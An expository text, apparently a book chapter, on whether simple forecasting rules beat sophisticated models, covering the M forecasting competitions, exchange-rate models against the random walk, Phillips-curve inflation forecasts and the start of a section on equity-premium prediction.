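Makridakis and his colleagues chose the M1 series by quota, to cover a range of sources, and acknowledged that the sample wasn't random. M3 and M4 were much larger, but a large collection can still be unrepresentative. Fildes (2020), in *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, compares M4's daily business series with a set of daily retail data. Automatic smoothing had an sMAPE of 1.7 percent on the M4 series and 11.1 percent on the retail data. It improved on the seasonal naive forecast by 15 percent on the M4 series and about 27 percent on the retail data. He advises companies to run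 a contest on their own data and to use the published competitions only to decide which methods to include.

M4 also left out series with many zeros. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviewed six contests that companies had run on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. In four of them, more than 98 percent of the series had some gaps in demand. Models that learned from many series at once tended to win these contests, and Bojer and Meldgaard suggested that the results might foreshadow M5's. The M4 organizers accepted that they had included too little high-frequency data and no outside information, and M5 was partly a response. But M5 covers only one retailer, so it remains uncertain how well its winners would do elsewhere.

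The choice of accuracy measure can reverse a ranking. On the M1 data, Naive 2 has an average percentage error of 17.7%, which beats automatic ARIMA at 18.9% and Theta at 20.3%. By MASE, ARIMA and Theta both beat Naive 2. A claim that one method won should therefore name the measure, preferably one that reflects the consequences of errors. For example, Gardner argued for squared errors in production planning because a factory can absorb several small errors more easily than one huge one. Some rankings depend less on the measure. The M4 runner-up led on all three measures for the M1 and M4 data, and on two of the three for M3.

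Critics were also right that some of the early competing methods were weak. Hand-picked ARIMA models were less accurate than simple smoothing in 1979, but automatic ones now have a lower MASE in all three columns of the table above because the procedures for choosing their terms have improved. The comparison somewhat favors newer methods, since their developers could already study the M1 and M3 data. Still, the 1979 result is evidence against an older version of ARIMA than the one used today.

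In most of the contests, the organizers also hid what the series were about, so entrants couldn't use much of the knowledge that a company's own forecaster would have. The statistician Paul Newbold objected more broadly to M1, arguing that a single competition can't settle such a complicated question, according to the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page. The organizers responded by holding more competitions, and the later ones changed the conclusion.

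### Pretrained models

The newest methods extend the pooling that worked in M5. Models such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM train on huge collections of series from many fields, and can then forecast a series that wasn't in the training data without further fitting. A short history is therefore less of a problem than it was for the neural networks of the M3 era.

GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark from Salesforce, compares pretrained models with traditional methods on data from several fields. In late 2025, the best pretrained models had scaled errors roughly 30 percent lower than those of the seasonal naive forecast. The errors of automatic ARIMA and Theta were much closer to those of the naive forecast.

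Researchers disagree about how much of this margin to believe, because test data can leak into training. Most obviously, the same series can appear in both, since training collections often include old public datasets and many benchmarks draw on the same sources. GIFT-Eval flags models with a known overlap, but that relies on developers knowing and reporting what they trained on.

Related series can leak information even when the training and test data don't overlap. Suppose a model is trained on Milan's electricity use through the end of 2020, then tested on forecasting Turin's from February 2020 onward. Its training data includes the lockdown's effect on Milan, which a forecaster working in February 2020 could not have known. The safest test is to fix the model first and then wait for new data, as in M2 and M6, but this takes much longer than running a benchmark.

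### How much of "simple beats sophisticated" is left

The rule that simple methods extrapolate at least as accurately as complex ones no longer holds in general. M4 and M5 are strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate when they learn from many related series. Pretrained models may be extending this advantage to series with little history of their own, but its exact size there is uncertain because of leakage of test data into the models' training data.

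The rule is more reliable for a single short series with no useful outside information. In that case, a damped trend, Theta or an average of standard methods is hard to beat by much, and a complicated model fitted to that series alone is likely to do worse. Even then, the simple method shouldn't be just repeating the last value. On the M4 data, the average of automatic smoothing and ARIMA had a MASE 28 percent lower than the last value's, and the much more complicated runner-up improved on that average by only another 4 percent.

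## Exchange rates: the random walk against economic models

The organizers of most forecasting competitions hid what each series measured, so theory had little chance to help. Exchange rates are a fairer test, because economists have detailed theories of what moves currencies and governments publish monthly figures on the supposed causes. The major currencies began to float in March 1973, and within a few years several models fitted their movements reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested these models on months outside the data used to fit them. None reliably beat the forecast that the exchange rate would not change.

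### Three theories in one equation

The three structural models they tested are all versions of the same equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m\*) + a₂(y − y\*) + a₃(r − r\*) + a₄(π − π\*) + a₅TB + a₆TB\* + u

The variable s is the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency, so a higher s means a weaker dollar. The logarithms of the money supply and real income are m and y, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, and TB is the cumulative trade balance. Starred variables are for the foreign country and unstarred ones are for the United States. The error term, u, is the part of s that the equation doesn't explain.

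All three theories start from the demand for money. If the United States has 10 percent more money and nothing else changes, American prices and the dollar price of foreign currency both eventually rise by 10 percent, so a₁ is 1 in theory.

The Frenkel–Bilson model assumes that prices adjust immediately, and it uses only money, income and interest rates. A higher American interest rate weakens the dollar in this model, because it makes people want to hold less money. The Dornbusch–Frankel model lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. In that model a higher interest rate strengthens the dollar for a given level of expected inflation, so the two models imply opposite signs for a₃. The Hooper–Morton model adds the trade balances and assumes that an unexpected American surplus raises the dollar's long-run value.

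### The 1983 test

Meese and Rogoff had monthly data up to June 1981 on the dollar's rate against the mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. They first fitted each model to the 45 months ending in November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added December's data, refitted every model and forecast again, repeating this each month to the end of the data.

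Meese and Rogoff also gave the models an unusual advantage by supplying the actual later values of their inputs. Forecasting next year's exchange rate with the equation normally requires predicting next year's money supply and interest rates, which is hard too. But a "forecast" of the mark for December 1978, made in December 1977, used the money supplies and interest rates of December 1978. If the models still lost, bad forecasts of the inputs could not be the reason.

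The models also used the last observed exchange rate to correct their forecasts. Suppose a model's equation gives a value of 50 cents for the mark when it trades at 45, and 90 percent of such a gap usually remains a month later. If the inputs don't change, correcting for this persistence gives a forecast of 45.5 cents for next month instead of 50. Without the correction, the models did much worse, especially one month ahead.

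The table gives RMSEs, roughly in percent, for a variant in which price levels replace money supplies and incomes. Meese and Rogoff tried this variant because American demand for money had become erratic. Its results were much like those of the original models.

| Exchange rate | Months ahead | Random walk | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
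| Dollar/mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Dollar/yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Dollar/yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Dollar/pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Dollar/pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Twelve months ahead, the models' errors were 1.09 to 1.48 times as large as the random walk's. The random walk forecast was also inaccurate, missing the yen by about 18 percent.

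Methods without economic theory did no better. Meese and Rogoff tried adding drift to the random walk, predicting each rate from its own past values, and predicting it from the past values of all the variables together. They also tried the forward rate, the price that traders agree on today for exchanging currencies at a later date. The forward rate beat the random walk only for the mark at twelve months. A fitted combination of all the forecasts never beat the random walk.

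A few of the many model variants did beat the random walk. For the yen against the mark, the Dornbusch–Frankel model had a twelve-month error of 16.0 percent, compared with 19.4 percent for the random walk. With that many attempts, some wins are likely by luck. The forecasts also overlap and cover less than five years, so the twelve-month results rest on about four separate years. Meese and Rogoff therefore claimed only that the models were not significantly better than the random walk, not that the random walk was significantly better than the models.

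### Were the coefficients to blame?

Forty-five months is not much data for fitting this many coefficients, so estimation error could have made the models forecast poorly even if the theory behind them was right.

To check this, Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, took the coefficients from theory and from earlier studies of money demand and prices instead of estimating them. For example, they let the response of money demand to income take five values between 0.5 and 1, and its response to interest rates five values between 3 and 10. With six settings for the persistence of the gap, this gave 150 versions of the Frenkel–Bilson model. The other two models had 330 and 660 versions. They estimated only the constant a₀ from the data.

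None of the 1,140 model versions beat the random walk for any of the three currencies at horizons under twelve months, even with the actual later values of the inputs. If a model had been right and only its fitted coefficients wrong, a version with coefficients close to the true ones should have beaten the random walk.

Some versions did beat the random walk at longer horizons. Three years ahead, the best Dornbusch–Frankel and Hooper–Morton versions had errors about half as large as the random walk's. But the best coefficients changed from one horizon to another, and Meese and Rogoff could identify them only after seeing the results. They call this evidence "essentially in-sample". When they ran the Dornbusch–Frankel model on predicted inputs, more than 90 percent of its versions did worse than the random walk at every horizon for the pound and the yen.

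The grid is good evidence that estimation error doesn't explain the models' poor forecasts at short horizons. It can't distinguish a wrong theory from a right one whose coefficients changed during the 1970s, because every version held its coefficients fixed. Meese and Rogoff suspected the money-demand equation, which had been failing in the United States since 1974. But leaving out the dollar improved the forecasts only for the yen against the mark, and they couldn't identify a main cause.

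### How a correct theory can lose

The strongest reply to these results is Engel and West's argument that even a correct theory would barely beat the random walk. The calculation can start from the Frenkel–Bilson model. Let F be the fundamentals, meaning relative money supplies less the effect of relative incomes. Suppose that the gap between two countries' interest rates equals the expected change in their exchange rate, as it should if investors are indifferent between the two currencies. The equation becomes

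s(t) = F(t) + λ × (expected s(t+1) − s(t))

where λ measures how strongly money demand responds to interest rates. Solving for today's rate gives

s(t) = (1 − b) × F(t) + b × expected s(t+1), with b = λ / (1 + λ)

The same equation holds next month and every month after that. Substituting it into itself repeatedly gives the present-value formula:

s(t) = (1 − b) × [F(t) + b × expected F(t+1) + b² × expected F(t+2) + …]

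So today's exchange rate is a discounted sum of current and expected future fundamentals, with discount factor b. Meese and Rogoff's range for λ is 3 to 10 with annual interest rates, or 36 to 120 with monthly rates, which puts b between 0.97 and 0.99. Even at 0.97, this month's fundamentals have a weight of only about 3 percent.

Now suppose that growth in the fundamentals tends to persist. Each month's change is φ times the previous month's change plus a surprise, e. Working through the sum gives

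change in s(t) = [φ(1 − b) / (1 − bφ)] × change in F(t−1) + e(t) / (1 − bφ)

Only the first term is predictable a month ahead. As b approaches 1, that term's coefficient approaches zero and the second term approaches e(t) / (1 − φ), so the exchange rate approaches a random walk.

With φ at 0.5 and b at 0.973, the predictable part makes up about 0.02 percent of the variance of monthly changes. A forecaster who knew the formula exactly would lower the RMSE by about 0.01 percent. One who had to estimate the coefficient would need more than 4,000 months of data, or about 340 years, just to match the random walk. If growth were far more persistent, with φ at 0.9, the forecaster would still need about 27 years of data.

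Engel and West's reply is weaker against the 1983 test. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the later values of the fundamentals, and in the example above, anyone with those values could work out the surprise and calculate the exchange rate exactly. To explain why the models still failed, a defender of the theory has to add that currencies move mostly on news about the more distant future or on unmeasured causes. If traders learn in January that the money supply will jump in June, the dollar falls in January, and June's money supply doesn't help explain June's exchange rate. This addition is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

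It does have one testable consequence, which is that exchange rates should help to predict fundamentals. Engel and West found modest evidence of this. Countries that mainly export raw materials provide a cleaner test, because world markets set their export prices. In 2010, Yu-chin Chen, Kenneth Rogoff and Barbara Rossi reported that the currencies of such countries, including Australia, Canada and Chile, helped to predict commodity prices. Predicting the currencies from commodity prices worked less reliably, as one would expect if exchange rates reflect expectations about a more distant future than commodity prices do.

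### Longer horizons and easier tests

The economist Nelson Mark revived interest in the models in 1995 by reporting that they helped at long horizons. Suppose a currency is 20 percent below its theoretical value, closes 2 percent of the gap each month, and also moves at random by about 3 percent a month. The expected recovery next month is 0.4 percent, which is too small to distinguish from the random movement. Over three years, the expected recovery is about 10 percent, compared with random movement of about 18 percent. But thirty years of data contain only ten separate three-year periods, so a good record at this horizon can easily be luck.

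Other researchers pooled data from many countries in a panel to estimate a single coefficient for all the currencies. Charles Engel, Nelson Mark and Kenneth West found that pooling and long horizons both improved the forecasts. But the extra countries add less information than they would if their currencies moved independently, because most currencies quoted in dollars move together when the dollar moves.

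Newer models replace the money supply with a Taylor rule, under which a central bank raises interest rates when inflation is too high or the economy overheats. These models predict that high American inflation will lead to higher American interest rates and a stronger dollar. Several studies reported that they beat the random walk, and Rossi's 2013 survey of the field ranked them above a number of alternatives. She also found that success depended on the predictor, the horizon, the years covered and the statistical test.

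The choice of statistical test strongly affects these comparisons. If an exchange rate is a random walk, the small changes that a fitted model predicts are noise. They raise the model's average squared error above the random walk's by an amount equal to their average square. In 2007, Todd Clark and West proposed a statistic that subtracts this amount before comparing the two errors.

Suppose the random walk has an average squared error of 9.0 and the model 9.2, and the model's predicted changes have an average square of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 9.2 gives the model an adjusted figure of 8.7, so the statistic favors the model even though anyone who used it would have made larger errors. The predictions do contain some information, since shrinking each one to 30 percent of its size would have lowered the average squared error to 8.955. But a forecaster could have made this tiny gain over the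 random walk only by knowing beforehand how much to shrink them.

Rogoff and Vania Stavrakeva objected in 2008 that researchers were treating results like this as proof of better forecasts. The statistic tests whether the variables have any predictive content, which is a reasonable question about a theory, but it doesn't show that the model had a lower RMSE than the random walk. Rogoff and Stavrakeva also found that some published results favoring the models depended on which years the test covered.

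Other critics reject RMSE itself. *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle* argues that the 1983 result comes from judging forecasts only by the size of their errors, and that broader measures overturn it. One such measure is whether a forecast gets the direction right. If a model predicts a rise of 5 percent and the euro rises by 1 percent, its error is four times that of the no-change forecast, but an American importer who bought euros early because of it would still have saved money. Some structural models do better on direction than on squared error. But a no-change forecast doesn't predict a direction, so the models are compared with a coin toss instead, and a model that beats a coin toss may still have larger errors than the random walk.

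### A better fit since 1999

Exchange rates have become easier to explain this century. *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think* (Engel and Wu, 2025) studied monthly changes in the dollar against seven currencies from January 1999 to August 2023. Engel and Wu used explanatory variables including inflation-adjusted interest rates, inflation and the American trade balance. They added measures of financial stress and of demand for safe, easily sold American government bonds, because investors buy dollars in a crisis.

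The equation explains from 24 percent of the variance for the pound to 38 percent for the Australian dollar. When fitted to data from 1973–1998 without the bond measure, it explains less than 10 percent for most currencies, and many coefficients have the wrong sign. The choice of the stress and bond variables partly reflects hindsight, because economists noticed after 2000 that these variables moved with the dollar. But interest rates and inflation contribute about as much to the fit as the other variables, and they come from the theories that failed in 1983.

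These figures measure how well the equation fits the data, not how well it forecasts. The equation explains this month's exchange rate with this month's interest rates and financial stress, so using it to forecast next month's rate would require forecasting both of those first. Even with those forecasts, the equation would leave most of each month's movement unexplained.

Engel and Wu also ran out-of-sample tests in the style of Meese and Rogoff, refitting the model every month on the previous twenty years of data. The model had no explanatory power in the older samples but a great deal in the recent ones. But they used the Clark–West statistic, so the result is better evidence of a real relationship than of smaller forecast errors. It is still a serious challenge to the 1983 paper, whose most surprising finding was that the models failed even when given the actual values of their inputs.

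They attribute the change to better monetary policy. To control inflation, a central bank has to raise interest rates by more than one percentage point for each extra point of inflation. Otherwise, borrowing becomes cheaper once adjusted for inflation, and expecting higher inflation can cause it. Exchange rates may then move on whatever traders believe. Once a central bank is credible, high inflation signals higher interest rates and a stronger currency. Since 1999, an extra point of American inflation has been associated with a dollar 0.2 to 0.7 percent stronger that month.

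The timing alone is weak evidence, because much else changed in the 1990s. Engel and Wu therefore compared countries whose policy became credible at different dates, and found that the link between exchange rates and the theory's variables strengthened after each country's change. They also found that when the American government announces higher inflation than expected, traders immediately expect higher interest rates and the dollar rises. This reaction is good evidence of how the dollar behaves now, but it can't show why the models failed in the 1970s.

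### Machine learning

More flexible methods haven't removed the difficulty of beating the random walk. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested machine-learning models on the Canadian dollar's rate against the American dollar in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*. The models forecast the rate one month ahead using only past exchange rates, and each was refitted as new data arrived. The test ran from December 2024 to May 2026.

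| Method | RMSE (Canadian dollars) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.0158 | 1.00 |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 1.25 |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 1.28 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | 1.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | 1.44 |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 1.49 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 0.0308 | 1.95 |

Agyekum and colleagues nevertheless report that linear regression beat the random walk by a statistically significant margin. That can't be right, because their test compares average squared errors and the regression had the larger one. Eighteen months is also too short a test to rank the methods with confidence.

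The paper's use of monthly averages of daily rates probably understates how badly the models lost to the random walk. Its random walk forecast repeats last month's average, whereas a real forecaster would repeat the latest daily rate. If daily rates follow a random walk, repeating the latest rate would lower the RMSE for the next month's average by about 29 percent. Meese and Rogoff had avoided the problem for the mark, the pound and the yen by using rates from single days.

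Agyekum and colleagues review other recent work, including more encouraging results for machine-learning models in which each effect must run in the direction economic theory predicts. Other tests they cite found small, fragile gains from complex models. If fixing the directions improves forecasts, that would fit the results for weighted sums of cues, where much of the regression's poor performance in small samples came from getting the signs wrong.

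## Inflation: last year's rate against the Phillips curve

For about fifteen years after 1984, American forecasters who used the Phillips curve did no better at predicting inflation than if they had repeated last year's rate. The curve links inflation to unemployment, and central banks have relied on it for decades. Theory should have a better chance with inflation than with exchange rates, because traders can bid away a predictable change in a currency but not in the price of groceries.

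In an earlier comparison, from 1972, Charles Nelson tested a large model of the American economy, built by the Federal Reserve and two universities, against equations that predicted each variable only from its own past. The equations mostly did better on new data. The same year, Ronald Cooper reported that none of several large models consistently beat equations of this kind. Nelson and Cooper tested the models without the adjustments that professional forecasters make by hand. Twenty years later, *Has Macro Forecasting Failed?* found that professional forecasts had lower errors on average than several naive rules.

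### The curve as a forecasting equation

In 1958, the economist A. W. Phillips found that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Milton Friedman and others objected that workers care about what their wages can buy, so they will demand higher raises once they expect inflation. In the 1970s, the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together, which the original curve could not explain.

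The revised version predicts the change in inflation instead of its level:

inflation over the next year − inflation over the last year = β × (u − u\*)

Here u is the unemployment rate and u\* is the rate at which inflation holds steady, known as the NAIRU ("non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment"). The slope β is negative. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001) reports that American data from 1960 to 1983 gave a u\* of about 6 percent and a slope of about −0.6. With these values, if inflation was 3 percent and unemployment was 5 percent, the inflation forecast was 3.6 percent. Fuller versions add recent changes in inflation and unemployment.

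In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared such models with a naive forecast that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the last four. The naive forecast is the same equation with β set to zero, so the comparison tested whether giving unemployment any weight improved the forecast.

For 1984 to 1999, the textbook Phillips curve's forecast error was 1.88 times that of last year's rate. The error was at least 4 percent larger than that of last year's rate for a version using an index of 85 economic indicators, and roughly equal to it for a version using lagged unemployment and inflation. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, count 264 variants in the study, with error ratios from 0.99 to 1.94.

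Atkeson and Ohanian also checked the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers, and found an error ratio of 1.01 from 1984 to 1996, almost a tie with the naive forecast. This is more surprising than the textbook curve's defeat, because the staff had a Phillips-curve model, many other data and their own judgement. But Gavin and Mandal found that policymakers' own inflation forecasts beat a naive model, and that staff forecasts up to 1996 were better still. The staff's record therefore seems to depend on the years and the naive rule chosen.

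The claim that these models predicted the direction of change no better than a coin flip was also too strong. Stock and Watson cite a 2002 study by Jonas Fisher and colleagues in which Phillips curves based on the index of 85 indicators got the direction right 60 to 70 percent of the time.

### Easier and harder at once

*Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) extended the comparison back to 1970. The table shows its results for year-ahead forecasts, converted to RMSEs (in percentage points) and error ratios.

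| Forecast | RMSE, 1970–83 | RMSE, 1984–2004 | Error ratio, 1970–83 | Error ratio, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's rate | 1.95 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inflation's own past changes | 1.89 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Phillips curve, unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| Phillips curve, factory capacity in use | 1.68 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| Drifting trend plus noise | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.02 |

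Every method forecast inflation much more accurately after 1984, but the naive forecast improved the most. The Phillips curves had been more accurate than the naive forecast before 1984 and were less accurate afterward.

The results also depend on the forecast horizon. For inflation over the next quarter, the unemployment version still beat last year's rate after 1984, with an error ratio of 0.88.

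The last row of the table is Stock and Watson's own model, which contains no economic theory. It splits inflation in each quarter into a trend and passing noise:

inflation(t) = trend(t) + noise(t)

trend(t) = trend(t − 1) + shock(t)

A shock changes the trend permanently, while noise lasts only one quarter. Exponential smoothing works well for this kind of series. The larger the shocks are relative to the noise, the more weight the newest value should get.

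From 1960 to 1983, the lasting shocks to inflation had a standard deviation of 0.91 points and the temporary noise 0.66. Most news about inflation was therefore lasting, and the best forecast put a weight of about 0.73 on the latest quarter and 0.20 on the one before. After 1984, the noise was almost unchanged at 0.61, but the shocks had shrunk to 0.26, so the best weights on the last four quarters became 0.34, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10, from the most recent back.

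The naive rule averages inflation over the last four quarters, giving each a weight of 0.25. These weights are close to the best ones for the later period but far from the best ones for the earlier period. The rule did so well in Atkeson and Ohanian's test because it happened to suit the years they studied.

An even older equation supports this explanation. In 1977, Charles Nelson and William Schwert published a trend-plus-noise model fitted to data from 1953 to 1971. It forecast poorly in the late 1970s, when shocks to the trend were large. After 1984, when the shocks were small again, the same model with its original parameters beat all the other methods that forecasters could have used at the time in 11 of 16 comparisons across four price indexes and four horizons.

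Stock and Watson don't recommend going back to it, because inflation could change again. They suggest refitting the model on the last ten years of data, as in the table, or letting the sizes of the shocks and the noise vary over time. They also warn that the differences between methods are estimated imprecisely. A 2006 study by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken concluded that much of the Phillips curve's apparent collapse could be due to chance.

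*Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* makes a different objection. It uses another purely statistical benchmark, in which current inflation can depend on future as well as past values, and finds that the Phillips curve's accuracy relative to that benchmark hardly changed in the 1980s.

### Why unemployment stopped helping

The Phillips curve became much flatter after 1984. In the earlier data, 4 percent unemployment implied that inflation would rise by about a point over the next year. In the later data, it implied a rise of a quarter of a point. That suggests a slope of roughly −0.125, so unemployment one point away from normal should move the forecast by about an eighth of a point. This effect is small compared with the naive forecast's error of 0.58 points. By the rule for dropping a weak cue, a forecaster would need more than twenty years of data before estimating the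 effect would improve the forecast.

Central banks may have caused the flattening. Suppose the Federal Reserve always raises interest rates by the right amount when low unemployment threatens to push up prices. Inflation would then stay at 2 percent whatever unemployment did, and a researcher would find no relation between the two. The theory would be true, and policymakers would be using it successfully, but it would be useless to an outside forecaster. Stock and Watson call better monetary policy the obvious explanation for the smaller shocks after 1984, though they don't claim to have shown it.

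For the same reason, the Phillips curve can still be useful to a central bank, which has to predict what an untried policy would do, even though the naive forecast is more accurate.

### When the average moves

Clements and Hendry's explanation of forecast failure is that averages shift while models stay put. Suppose inflation has averaged 2 percent for thirty years and tends to close half of any gap from that average within a year. A model fitted to those years forecasts

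2 + 0.5 × (last year's rate − 2)

Now inflation rises to 6 percent and stays there. Both the model and the naive forecast predict 2 percent for the first year and miss by 4 points. In each later year, the naive forecast correctly predicts 6 percent, while the model predicts 4 percent, which is 2 points too low. Over the first five years, the model's RMSE is 2.53, against 1.79 for the naive forecast.

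Refitting the model corrects its forecasts slowly. After five years at 6 percent, the average of all 35 years is still only 2.6 percent. Clements and Hendry discuss a faster method, adding the model's latest error to its next forecast. This raises the forecast from 4 percent to 6 percent, but it also adds noise when nothing has shifted.

If inflation instead jumps to 6 percent for one year and then falls back to 2, the naive forecast misses by 4 points twice, while the model misses by 4 points and then by 2. Repeating the last value therefore works well when a shift lasts but badly when it is temporary, and a forecaster in the middle of a jump can't easily tell which kind it is.

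The Phillips curves that Atkeson and Ohanian tested don't predict that inflation will return to an old average, but their u\* can go out of date in the same way. If u\* has fallen from 6 to 5 percent and unemployment is 5 percent, the old equation predicts that inflation will rise by 0.6 points every year, but inflation doesn't rise. The San Francisco Fed (2002) lists workforce changes among the reasons u\* can move. It also mentions productivity, which weakens the link from wages to prices. Something like this happened in the late 1990s, when fast productivity growth that nobody had yet measured held inflation down despite low unemployment.

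### Where the experts did well

Inflation also provides some of the best evidence for expert forecasters. Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei reported in 2007 that surveys of forecasters and households nearly always beat their best statistical model of inflation from 1985 to 2002. In *Forecasting Inflation* (2013), Faust and Wright ran a larger comparison and found that surveys based on judgement beat the models, often by a wide margin.

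Ang and his colleagues suggest that professionals may notice structural changes before an equation reflects them. An economist who hears that the central bank has adopted an inflation target can change her forecast the same day, while a regression needs years of new data. Experts also have information that the models lack, such as this week's petrol prices. Meehl's clinicians often had extra information too, and it rarely helped them, but inflation forecasters get regular feedback on their mistakes.

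Faust and Wright also tested a much simpler forecast. They took only two numbers from the survey, the experts' estimate of inflation in the current quarter and their long-run forecast, and drew a smooth path between them. If the experts put inflation at 4 percent now and 2 percent in the long run, a straight four-quarter path would be 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2. This forecast did about as well as the full survey, so the experts' useful knowledge seems to be mostly about where inflation is now and where it will settle.

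### The surge of 2021 and after

Nearly all of this evidence predates the pandemic, and most of it comes from years when inflation barely moved. The surge that began in 2021 is a harder test of the rules.

Every December, the Federal Reserve's policymakers publish their forecasts for the coming year and their estimate of inflation in the year just ending. The naive forecast repeats that estimate, so anyone could have made it the same day. The outcome in the table is the policymakers' estimate from one year later. The Phillips curve forecast uses the 1960–83 slope of −0.6 and the policymakers' figures for unemployment and its long-run level. The table's figures are percentages.

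| Year | Outcome | Last year's rate | Always 2 | Policymakers | Phillips curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| 2022 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 2023 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 2024 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| RMSE | | 2.24 | 2.26 | 2.07 | 2.89 |

All four forecasts missed the surge. The policymakers then expected it to pass quickly, and their forecast for 2022 was 3 points too low, while the naive forecast was nearly right. For 2023, the policymakers were nearly right and the naive forecast was 2.8 points too high. The policymakers were slightly more accurate over the five years, but would have been less accurate without 2023. Five forecasts, two of them very inaccurate, are too few to show which method is better.

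The old Phillips curve did worst, mainly because high unemployment after the lockdowns led it to predict falling prices for 2021. That curve is a crude version of the theory. The economist Robert Gordon's "triangle" model also includes food, energy and import prices, and would have raised its inflation forecast once those rose. It would still have needed a forecast of those prices to predict the surge in advance.

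Before the pandemic, Gagnon and Collins (2019) argued in *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve* that when inflation is low, the curve can be flat at high unemployment and steep at low unemployment. Suppose a fall in unemployment from 6 to 5 percent adds 0.1 points to inflation, but a fall from 4 to 3 percent adds a full point. A researcher whose data come mostly from the flat part will conclude that unemployment hardly affects inflation. Gagnon and Collins thought the economy had been on the flat part for most of the previous twenty years, and that a bent curve implied moderate increases in inflation over the next few years.

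Inflation did rise, but the timing doesn't fit the curve well. Inflation reached about 5 percent in the spring of 2021, when unemployment was still near 6 percent and the economy should have been on the curve's flat part. In 2023, Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed measuring the labour market by job vacancies per unemployed person, with a curve that steepens once vacancies outnumber the unemployed. The drop in vacancies helps explain how inflation could fall in 2023 without a rise in unemployment. Their explanation is plausible, but they chose the measure after seeing the surge, so it is still untested as a forecasting method. Vacancies also overtook the unemployed only around the time inflation reached 5 percent.

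The Bank of England also made large errors in these years, but *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks. Large errors are only weak evidence that a forecaster is poor if simple rules made large errors over the same period.

Steil complains in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are worse than private ones and, beyond a year, converge to its inflation target. A forecast that converges can still do well, because Faust and Wright's smooth path also converges to a long-run value and did as well as the surveys. But forecasters can go wrong by assuming that inflation will converge on schedule. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Using Rules for Benchmarking* (2025), policymakers in December 2025 expected inflation excluding food and energy to be 3.0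 percent for that year and 2.5 percent in 2026. A year earlier, they had forecast 2.5 percent for 2025.

Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters were almost equally accurate before the pandemic. A 2026 Dallas Fed comparison covers 318 staff forecasts from July 1980 to December 2019. The staff had an average squared error of 1.63, and Blue Chip, a survey of private forecasters, had 1.58. A simple average of the two forecasts had a lower error than either, at 1.54.

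### Newer models

*Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (Bargman, Medda and Sharma, 2026) tries to improve the Phillips curve by replacing the unemployment rate with a hidden variable estimated from several indicators. It tests 3,968 randomly generated combinations on American inflation from 1983 to early 2025. These models reliably beat traditional Phillips curves six to eight quarters ahead, and they were more likely to beat a forecast based on past inflation alone. This general pattern is better evidence than the result of any single model. Letting the latest forecast error carry over into the next forecast improved Phillips curves of every kind, as one would expect if Stock and Watson are right about trend and noise.

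Machine learning has so far changed forecasting methods more than the conclusions about which models work. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) used neural networks and a large set of economic and financial series to forecast American unemployment one month ahead. Shrinking the fitted weights was essential, while allowing for curved relationships added little accuracy. This is only limited evidence about a bent Phillips curve, because they forecast unemployment rather than inflation, and one month is much shorter than the horizons that matter for inflation.

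## Stock returns: the historical mean against predictive variables

Inflation often stays near its latest value, but last year's stock return is almost no guide to next year's, so the naive forecast for the stock market is the historical mean. Economists usually forecast the equity premium, the market's return including dividends minus the interest rate on Treasury bills (the American government's short-term debt). The premium averaged 4.85 percent a year from 1872 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percent, according to Welch and Goyal's *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2007). An investor without any theory would forecast a premium of about 5 percent for the next year and would usually miss by a wide margin.

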